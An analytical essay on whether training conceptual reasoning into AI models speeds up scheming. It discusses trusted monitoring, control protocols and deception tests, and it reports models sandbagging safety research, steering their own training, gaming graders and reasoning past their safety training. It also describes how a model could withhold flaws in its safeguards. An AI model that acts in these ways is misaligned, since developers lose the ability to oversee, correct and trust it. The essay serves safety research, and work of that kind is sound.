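The argument is that better reasoning could help misaligned models scheme. Training has already given models some motives their developers didn't intend, which show up when a model flatters a user or games a test. Each lapse does some harm but usually ends with the task. Scheming would take more abstract reasoning. A model would have to recognise that it has an aim its developers don't share, and that they would train the aim away if they noticed it. It would also have to judge that behaving well for now serves the aim better than acting on it, then stick to that policy through thousands of unrelated tasks. A model gets no quick feedback on such judgments, so one that is bad at conceptual reasoning may never work out that it should hide its aim.

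williawa adds that this weakness is nearly independent of the skills a model would need to succeed at a takeover. While the weakness lasts, models could get much better at writing software and running experiments, and people could use them for safety research with less fear of a hidden agenda. Conceptual training would end that period early. Coherent misaligned agents would arrive sooner by the calendar and at a lower level of other skills, so people would get less help from narrower AI first. On this view the work would fail even by its own standard, and it would endanger most other plans for using AI to speed up safety research.

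Better reasoning could undermine plans such as AI control, in which developers often use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes "trustedness evaluations", which test whether a model is capable enough that it could plausibly be scheming. A model below that level can serve as a monitor. If conceptual training pushed the monitor above that level, the developer would have to use a weaker one.

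An older essay, *Deep Deceptiveness*, gives a reason to doubt that developers could simply train the deception out. If deceiving people would advance an AI's goals, then as the AI's ways of thinking become more general, they tend to combine to exploit this fact, even though none of them looks deceptive alone. For example, an AI research assistant might learn to leave out details that would distract a reader, and to plan around whatever could delay its work. Both are good habits, but together they could produce a report that omits the one result that would have made someone stop the project.

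The protection williawa describes is temporary, because models' conceptual reasoning is improving even without a special effort. The dispute is about how much useful work people can do before that protection disappears.

### Which two models to compare

Both sides could accept that, of two models with equal general capability, the better conceptual reasoner is more likely to scheme. The main reply instead compares models that are equally good at conceptual reasoning. Special training would let a developer get expert-level judgment from a smaller model. That model would be worse at reasoning without writing anything down and at recognising tests, and both abilities help a schemer stay hidden. The developer could therefore trust the tests more, and would have more time left to run them.

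Invented scores can show how the two comparisons fit together. Suppose general skill rises by one point a month, and conceptual skill trails it by 20 points normally or by 10 with a special effort. The developer can defer to a model once its conceptual skill reaches 100, but can't safely use it for anything once its scheming-risk score passes 107. This score equals general skill, conceptual skill or their average, depending on which of them makes scheming likely.

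| What the risk depends on | General skill at which safe use ends | Risk when conceptual skill reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| General skill only | 107 with or without the effort | 120 without the effort, 110 with it |
| Both equally | 117 without, 112 with | 110 without, 105 with |
| Conceptual skill only | 127 without, 117 with | 100 with or without |

In the middle row, williawa is right that the effort has a downside, since people lose five months of safe help from AI. But without it the developer could never safely defer, because the risk has already reached 110 by the time the model's judgment is good enough. With the effort, the developer has two months in which it can safely defer. The bottom row is closest to williawa's view. People lose ten months of safe help, and the effort doesn't make deferring safer, though it makes deferring possible ten months earlier. In the top row, people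 lose no safe help, but the effort is too small to bring the risk below the limit.

The reply also assumes that the developer responds to the improvement by deferring to a weaker model. If the developer defers only when general skill reaches 120, regardless of the improvement, the effort raises the risk in the middle row from 110 to 115. If it never defers, people will still have to check the AI's work, which will limit what the AI achieves however well it reasons. The effort would then bring most of the added danger and little of the benefit.

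Redwood Research seems to think the top row is closer to the truth. It expects the chance of severe, undetected misalignment to rise mainly with opaque reasoning and with training methods such as reinforcement learning on very long tasks. It thinks that if models keep writing down their reasoning in a form people can follow, such misalignment may become plausible only once they are very capable and have a lot of freedom to act. A model that had to write out its reasoning to plan a deception would be fairly easy to catch, even if it were very good at philosophy. But reading what models write would help little if they can do the same reasoning without writing it down.

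Larger models may not be more likely to want to scheme, either. Many unintended motives seem to come from badly designed training tasks and careless grading. If larger models need far fewer tasks, people could design and grade each one more carefully. A weaker model would be easier to contain, but it wouldn't necessarily have better motives.

### An early schemer or a late one

One reader of Redwood's plan suggested improving conceptual reasoning quickly, because today's models would be bad at scheming. These models still write down much of their reasoning and may be unable to hide a plan, so it might be better for them to become reflective now than when they are stronger. The reader remained torn, though, worrying that the training would make models more likely to examine their own goals and discover that they are misaligned.

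Redwood Research has guessed how fast the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, if its developer takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. Its figures, which it calls very uncertain, put the risk from AI that triples the pace of AI research at about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover. That rises to 5 percent for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25 percent for AI that can fully automate it. As an invented example, if conceptual training doubled the risk at every level but let a developer defer to the tenfold system without building the fully automated one, the risk would be 10 percent instead of 25. For that developer, the training would have to multiply the risk by more than five to make things worse. But a developer who went on to full automation anyway would face a risk of 50 percent.

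A scheming model too weak to take over can still do harm. Redwood Research points out that it could sabotage safety research while doing the job its company gave it, which takes less capability than escaping human control and much less than outcompeting humanity. williawa fears this kind of loss.

Poor judgment can also make a misaligned model dangerous. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that reinforcement learning or a character picked up from training text can make a model seek power without having calculated that power would serve some other goal. If the model is also very good at a skill whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but bad at judging how each action fits into a larger plan, it may carry out dangerous steps in a scheme that could never have worked. Taylor expects this risk to arrive before the risk from AI that seeks power rationally, and recommends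 limiting the options open to models.

So the weakness that protects people in williawa's account could get them hurt in Taylor's. Better judgment would stop some of these hopeless attempts. But a model that realises its plan can't work yet may give up on it or wait for a better moment, and an observer would have trouble telling which. A failed attempt at least warns people, so conceptual training might replace visible damage with a danger that is harder to notice.

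### Evidence about ability and evidence about motive

A test can show that a model is able to deceive people without showing that it is inclined to. Besides ability and inclination, a third source of risk is that people give more capable models more work and more freedom, and check them less. Conceptual training is meant to lead to this greater reliance, so it could raise the risk even if it didn't change the model's goals or its ability to hide them.

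Some of the evidence on motive comes from training unrelated to ethics or deception. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* quotes a study by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of models trained to reason on harmless mathematics or coding problems. Afterwards, the models sometimes reasoned their way around their safety training. When asked to help with a theft, for instance, a model might assume that the user was a security professional, though nothing in the request suggested it. Yong and Bach found this in many open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, and report that the models did it despite being aware that the requests were harmful.

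This partly supports williawa, since training in reasoning unintentionally weakened a safeguard. But the models were complying with a user, not secretly pursuing a goal of their own. They also came to comply through bad reasoning, by inventing a premise. A model trained to judge arguments well might notice that the premise had no support, or might invent a more plausible one.

To isolate motive, researchers could take versions of one model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. They could teach each version that its grader rewards one thing and that its users or developers want another, then see which it follows. If later versions followed the grader more often, training would probably have changed the model's motives.

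A later version would probably be better at guessing what a grader wants. Telling every version this would remove much of that advantage, but not all of it, since later versions might also be better at applying what they had just learned. Pleasing a grader also doesn't require a concealed long-term plan. Such a result would therefore mainly support williawa's first premise, that training gives models motives nobody intended. It would be much weaker evidence for the second, that weak reasoning keeps those motives from turning into scheming.

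The method of conceptual training may matter too. Reinforcement learning with another model as the grader may teach a model to please graders, which are easy to fool in this field. Training on a fixed set of carefully judged arguments would give a model less opportunity to learn this, though it might still learn the raters' tastes.

The newest models show more of the reasoning that scheming would require. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, the LessWrong writer N8 Programs (2026) describes "sparks of scheming" in three of them. GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on safety research. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 took into account how training would change it. In one training environment, Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer to a question was wrong but suspected that it would be graded as correct. The model correctly concluded that training would favor an answer chosen for the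 score over an honest one, and it sometimes gave the answer it expected to score better.

The stated motives were often benign. GLM-5.3 expressed concern that dishonest shortcuts would contaminate its training data, and it described resisting shutdown as a pattern that training must not reinforce. N8 Programs says these behaviours are not coherently integrated enough, or not insidious enough, to count as real scheming. Better conceptual reasoning might well make them more coherent, as williawa fears, but it might not make the motives worse. A model that thought more carefully about why honesty matters could become more committed to it. Still, a model that steers its own training for good reasons takes a decision away from its developers, who have only the model's own account of those reasons.

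*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues, more reassuringly, that the first models plausibly capable of scheming gave some reasons for comfort that theorists hadn't publicly predicted. The essay acknowledges that models can arrive at scheming as a strategy under pressure, and that their misbehaviour has surprised developers. It limits its conclusion to systems that are not vastly superhuman. This evidence counts against assuming that scheming follows automatically once a model can reason well enough, but it can't show how much further improvement is safe.

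None of this work improved a model's conceptual reasoning and then measured whether the model became more deceptive. A laboratory that trained copies of one model on different material to look for spillover into AI research could also teach each copy that its grader rewards something other than what its developers want. If the copy with better judgment more often chose what the grader rewards than the other copies did, that would be the first direct evidence for williawa's prediction. If it didn't, the result would be less conclusive, because a model with better judgment might be more likely to realise that it was being tested.

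### Skill without trust

The LessWrong critic of differential acceleration has a different objection, which would apply even if better reasoning made models no more likely to scheme. An AI has to be both competent and trustworthy before people hand it conceptual alignment research, and the critic expects trustworthiness to be harder to achieve. Developers still can't reliably prevent models from flattering users, and they may face worse problems as they scale up training. Experiments can't easily confirm that a model is aligned, so people would need a lot of confidence in it before relying on its answers.

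A simple calculation shows when an AI's skill matters more than its trustworthiness, and when it matters less. Suppose half of all proposed safety plans have a fatal flaw, and a developer asks an AI to review them. A sincere model rejects some of the flawed plans and none of the sound ones, while a scheming model approves every plan. The table shows how often a plan the AI approves has a fatal flaw.

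| Share of flaws a sincere model catches | 20 percent chance that the model is scheming | 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 38 percent | 34 percent |
| 90 percent | 22 percent | 13 percent |
| 99 percent | 17 percent | 6 percent |

When the model is a poor judge, making it more skilful helps much more than making it more trustworthy. Once it catches 90 percent of flaws, trustworthiness matters much more. If there were a 20 percent chance that the model was scheming, about 17 percent of approved plans would be flawed even if it could spot every flaw.

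Oesterheld's answer to the critic is that current models are aligned well enough for ordinary improvements to make them more useful for alignment research, and that this will remain true as long as they stay about as aligned as they are now. Models score near chance at judging safety proposals, which suggests they have plenty of room to improve. But GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research itself, which is a problem for his view.

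He also argues that when misalignment makes a model unhelpful, the remedy often resembles ordinary capability work, such as making an AI grader harder to fool. That is plausible for flattery or carelessness, because a grader that recognises weak arguments stops rewarding a model for writing them, and the model becomes both more useful and better behaved. It is less plausible for scheming, because a scheming model could write answers that the grader rates highly during training and save its bad advice for a question that matters. Better grades wouldn't distinguish it from an aligned model.

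People could delay the problem by starting with the alignment research they can check by experiment or formal proof. AI could do a great deal of this research, and some of the results might help people decide when to trust it with the conceptual work. Checking all the conceptual work directly would be nearly as hard as doing it. Methods such as debate between models could let people oversee ten times as much work as they could do alone, but not a hundred times as much, according to a guess in one summary of the case for deferring to AI.

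Even if an AI far beyond human ability sincerely wanted to consult people, doing so might not help. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, compares this to a family asking its dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have a useful opinion about whether to eat before going to the park, but it has never been abroad, and even after the move it will understand little of what happened. People would have to establish trust while they can still follow most of what the AI does.

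### Skills that nobody is trying to teach

Oesterheld is more worried about accidentally teaching models to defeat safeguards, a skill no company is trying to train, than about helping them do AI research. Conceptual training could teach this skill without mentioning safeguards. Most of Cooper and colleagues' index tests whether a model can tell a strong objection from a weak one. A developer's case that its safeguards are adequate is also an argument, often one that no experiment can fully test, and a model that is good at finding the weakest step in a philosopher's argument may be good at finding it in the developer's. The decision theory questions raise a similar concern, because some of them are about how an agent should act when dealing with near copies of itself. An AI company runs many copies of the same model, and its safeguards may depend on those copies not cooperating against it.

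Safety researchers want these skills when they look for holes in their own plans. They can ask a model for every flaw it can find and fix those flaws before using the plan, which gives them an advantage over a scheming model that has to find one they missed. But that advantage depends on the model reporting what it finds, and if it is also the model the safeguards have to contain, it can leave a flaw off the list. A developer could ask a second model to look for the same flaws, but this would help only if the two models didn't share a reason to withhold them.

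## How researchers could control the order in practice

Nobody has yet measured how much improvements in conceptual reasoning carry over to AI research or scheming, so anyone who works on them now accepts a risk of unknown size. Researchers can limit the damage if they guess wrong, mostly by choosing work that is hard to misuse and by deciding in advance what would make them stop.

### Choosing work that spreads slowly

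The easiest precaution is to measure a skill before trying to improve it. Researchers may find that a training project is unnecessary because models will reach the desired level before the project could finish. williawa doubts that work on conceptual reasoning would help in the way its supporters want, and good measurements could settle that question too. But a published test gives AI companies a target. A cautious group could publish scores and keep most of the questions private, though this would make the scores harder for outsiders to check.

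If the group goes on to train models, a narrow dataset is generally safer than a new technique because it is harder for rivals to copy. Anyone who heard of the five-word prompt "Let's think step by step" could use it the same day on any subject. The LessWrong critic of differential acceleration warns that even vague details may be enough to reproduce a technique. A rival who heard about a dataset of a thousand carefully rated critiques would still have to get the ratings.

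This protection is weaker than it looks, because the data is inexpensive to collect. The Redwood team's raters needed at least several minutes for each critique and sometimes more than half an hour. At an assumed average of 15 minutes, a thousand critiques would take 250 hours. Even at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, they would cost $37,500, a trivial sum for a large AI company. A rival is held back more by the difficulty of finding people whose judgments agree, or by a lack of interest in the data.

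Oesterheld has suggested some projects of this slower-spreading kind. One is to give philosophers microphones and record their discussions. Another is to take an existing method, in which one model grades another's answers, and do the tedious work of adapting it to philosophy, such as writing the questions and the grader's instructions. The instructions are closer to a technique than to data, though, since a good set might fit on a page and work in other fields.

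### Deciding who gets to see it

Researchers can't take back a dataset once others have copied it, and a copy works as well as the original. The Redwood team therefore first offered part of its main dataset to other researchers by request. Applicants had to read a data-sharing policy and fill in a form. The team would usually consider only people or organisations it knew, or whose work it could evaluate very easily, for instance because someone it trusted vouched for them, as it didn't have the capacity to assess others properly. It hadn't decided how to share the data in the long term. It also offered its prompts for critiquing arguments on request, although recipients could pass those on even more easily.

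Release by request controls who receives the data but does little to control what they do with it. It also tends to exclude capable strangers, some of whom might find problems that the team's acquaintances would miss.

Researchers could also share work privately with AI companies, which can test it on models that outsiders can't train. They would need some way to hold a company to the agreed use, because a company that receives a method for improving philosophical judgment can try it on coding too, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. Sharing with only one company may give it an advantage over its rivals. Researchers could avoid this by sharing with all of them, but that is close to publishing.

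The LessWrong critic wants people who do dual-use research to invite a lot of criticism, in public unless the idea itself is dangerous, and to register a policy for handling dangerous findings in advance. Deciding early helps because a team that has just found an exciting method has a strong incentive to judge it harmless. The policy could name a result that triggers secrecy, such as an unexpected improvement in coding, and an outsider who decides what happens next. It would still fail if nobody recognised the danger. Step-by-step prompting looked fairly harmless in 2022, and a team with such a policy would probably have published it anyway.

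### When the most optimistic group decides

Such a policy binds only the team that adopts it. If several groups can each take a step that affects everyone, the group most optimistic about it decides for all of them. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can cause harm even if every group is careful and means well.

Suppose five groups independently discover a technique and consider publishing it. Publication would do one unit of harm, but each group's estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each group then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. With ten groups it is 82 percent.

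If the five groups agree to follow a majority vote, the chance of publication falls to about 3 percent. Requiring everyone's consent would lower it further. But for a technique that did one unit of good, requiring everyone's consent would block publication 58 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent under a majority vote.

To vote, the groups have to know about one another, and they have to describe the technique without giving it away. The vote also won't help much unless their errors are fairly independent. People who work on conceptual reasoning read the same essays and share many assumptions, and if all five groups made exactly the same error, the chance of publication would be 16 percent with or without a vote. Giving some votes to opponents of the work would therefore help.

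A group that can't arrange a vote can still ask why nobody else has published. If others probably had the same idea and kept quiet, their silence is evidence that publishing is a mistake, but it means very little if the idea is new.

### Testing for side effects

Better measurements would make these estimates depend less on optimism. *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a 2026 proposal on the WX Blog by someone who wants to improve AI reasoning but met strong objections about dual use, recommends that researchers define the qualities they think are good for safety, then measure them against harmful ones such as strategic deception. For example, researchers would test how far gains in probabilistic consistency also raise a model's propensity or ability to deceive. The eventual aim is a benchmark on which progress favours safe superintelligence over unsafe superintelligence,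 but the proposal has no results yet.

Consistency is fairly easy to score, but improving it isn't obviously safe. People can question a model more easily if its beliefs fit together, but a model also needs consistency to keep up a lie through many questions.

A researcher could train one copy of a model to be more consistent, keep a comparison copy, and give both the same trials. The researcher would test ability by telling the models to deceive someone, and propensity by giving them something to gain from deception without telling them to deceive. If the more consistent copy lied better when told to but no more often otherwise, the training would make a misaligned model more dangerous but, as far as the trials could show, would not have made this one misaligned.

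If developers train models to score well on the benchmark and deception lowers the score, a model that hides its deception from the test will score as well as an honest one. Developers would therefore have to keep the deception trials out of training and replace them regularly.

When deception rises, a team needs to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. With such measurements, a team might be able to change the part of its training that caused the increase and keep the rest.

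### What would count as readiness

Passing a side-effect test would show only that one training project had done little harm. People need much stronger evidence before they stop checking an AI's work. In Redwood Research's plan for deferring to AI, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny would first deal with anything that could make tests of behaviour highly misleading. This includes scheming and inputs that attackers introduce after the tests. Such inputs could turn the AI against its developers and perhaps spread from copy to copy.

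Developers would then build tests of both alignment and skill and use them to improve their models, while trying to avoid overfitting, where a model gets better at the tests but not at the work. People won't be able to check much of that work, so some of the tests have to establish that good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. A developer might train an AI to review safety plans on subjects where experts can spot flaws quickly, then test it on a subject where experts need weeks. Several successes of this kind would give some reason to expect another on a subject where nobody can find the flaws, particularly if the developer had predicted each result.

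Greenblatt and Stastny also want the AI to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while it reflects and learns more about its situation. They guess that most of the difficulty lies in safely matching top human experts for any reasonable period, such as a month. At thirty times human speed, an AI could do a month's work in a day, but experts would need far longer to judge the result.

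They say that nobody really knows what level of judgment and alignment is enough. But for AI that roughly matches the best human safety researchers, developers could measure at least part of readiness. Experts could plant fatal flaws in 300 varied safety plans and mix them with real plans, so that the AI couldn't tell which were tests. If it reported every planted flaw, the developer could be 95 percent confident that it missed no more than about 1 percent of flaws like these. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) Top experts would also have to review the same plans, to show whether the flaws were hard enough to find to make the test useful.

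This result would provide little evidence about flaws that no expert would think to plant. It therefore couldn't establish readiness for superintelligence, whose plans might fail in ways people wouldn't understand even afterwards.

Developers may also use a much lower standard. Greenblatt and Stastny describe an "indifference point", at which deferring to AI looks no worse than the alternatives. The alternatives get worse as time runs out, so a developer could reach this point while still thinking that deference was extremely risky. The point also depends on how likely it is that showing others the danger would persuade them to act differently, which Greenblatt and Stastny admit is somewhat circular. Anyone who wants epistemic work to wait for alignment should ask for a fixed test, like the one with planted flaws, so that a developer can't declare itself ready just because it has run out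 of better options.

### Letting the tools decide when to stop

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has suggested another kind of stopping rule, in which people who build AI tools for forecasting and analysis use those tools to judge whether further improvements are worth making, and stop if the expected value turns negative. The contributor thinks this rule could cap the harm that well-meaning work does. They also doubt that AI companies would, on balance, use better tools just to build AI faster, because the companies would have to become smarter about building AI without becoming much smarter about making it safe. They concede that the outcome could be really bad if AI developers were much better than others at using the tools and the tools didn't help or persuade them to work on alignment.

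The rule is circular because it relies on the tool to judge its own effects well before they become serious. Suppose, on an invented scale of quality, that a tool starts to speed up dangerous research at 60 but gives reliable advice about this only at 80. Builders who followed the rule would do harm between 60 and 80 without a reliable warning. If the two numbers were reversed, the rule would work. Nobody knows which threshold comes first, and a tool that can't yet give reliable advice can't settle the question.

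A biased tool makes this worse. If it overrates ingenious arguments, it will probably overrate ingenious arguments for improving the tool itself. Even a correct warning helps only if people act on it, and their jobs may depend on the project. A warning also can't undo the release of a technique.

Part of the idea is still useful. Builders could let the tool halt work but not approve it. Any warning would then start a review by people, but a reassuring answer would never override a limit set in advance. Builders could also ask the tool to predict the side effects of each experiment, then compare its predictions with the results to learn how far to trust its warnings. A misaligned tool could block research that might expose it, so the review would have to be quick and independent of the tool.

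### Slowing the whole field

A group that pauses its own work can't make others pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world doesn't have these tools yet, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to do it. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

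In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to keep working together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This resembles the condition some people want to place on epistemic work, and it has the same problem, because there is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of progress.

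In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued the same month that companies had to slow their progress on capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend. During this period, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

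Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned, while the length of the pretraining delay depends on results that Anthropic itself judges.

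Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that waiting 14 days before using each new model is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic could build six more generations of models before losing the ability to stop its AI, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He says even this overstates the delay, because it assumes no progress during the wait. In practice the company could keep using its previous model. If the new model would double the pace of research, 14 days of work with the old one would achieve as much as seven with the new one, so each wait would delay research by seven days and six waits would delay it by 42. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the sixth generation by 180 to 270 days.

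A waiting period may change the order of progress more than its overall speed. Anthropic's rule covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers could use the new model from the first day. The wait temporarily weakens the link Byrnes sees between better AI help and danger. At thirty times human speed, each copy of the model could do 14 months of safety work in 14 days, or about five years' worth in 60 days. Much of this work would be wasted if the model had poor judgment, so a waiting period makes good conceptual reasoning more valuable.

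The rule also has a gap. Anthropic promises not to use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which doesn't cover safety projects that improve capabilities by accident, the very kind people disagree about. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to see how it classifies such work. Amodei's outline includes evaluators embedded in AI companies, who might be able to check.

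### One project, several gates

A hypothetical nonprofit wants to train models on 2,000 rated critiques to find flaws in safety plans. It starts with a small open model. Before training, it writes down three limits and appoints five outside reviewers, two of whom oppose the project.

| Question | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would models learn this soon anyway? | Expert level at least 12 months away | 18 months away on the current trend | Continue |
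| Does general capability rise too? | At least three months of conceptual progress per month of general progress | Six months against 13 days | Continue |
| Does the model deceive more? | Top of the 95 percent range below 2 percentage points | Rise of 3 points, with a range of 0.2 to 5.8 | Stop |

The third result comes from 500 trials with each of two copies. The comparison copy deceived someone in 20 of them and the trained copy in 35. The group had also planned too few trials. Even if both copies had deceived someone 20 times, the top of the range would have been 2.4 points, so a project with no measured increase would have failed as well. About 740 trials per copy would have been enough for such a project to pass.

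The group stops training and keeps its critiques as a test. It then discovers that the model had learned to please another model that graded its answers. It trains a new copy on fixed human ratings instead, and runs 1,500 new trials each with this copy and the comparison copy. The new copy deceives someone in 66 trials and the comparison copy in 60, a rise of 0.4 percentage points with an uncertainty range that reaches 1.8, so the new copy passes. But a group that kept trying new versions would eventually pass by luck, so its policy should allow only one more attempt, with new trials.

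Four reviewers vote to share the ratings with researchers the group knows, and only one votes to publish the training method. The group releases the ratings on request and keeps the method private.

The research group has so far tested its method only on a small model, and side effects may grow with model size. To find out whether they do, the group takes the method to an AI company that has just finished training a new frontier model and follows a 14-day waiting period like Anthropic's. The company can ask the new model to review safety plans immediately. If it wants the model to write critiques for training its successor, it should wait the 14 days, because that work is meant to make a future model more capable. Under Amodei's proposed law, the wait would be 60 to 90 days.

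The company could use the two weeks to repeat the deception trials with a large model. That might be enough time to run them but not to find the cause of a bad result. If the trials went badly, the company could still go ahead on day 15, because the waiting period doesn't require a passing result.
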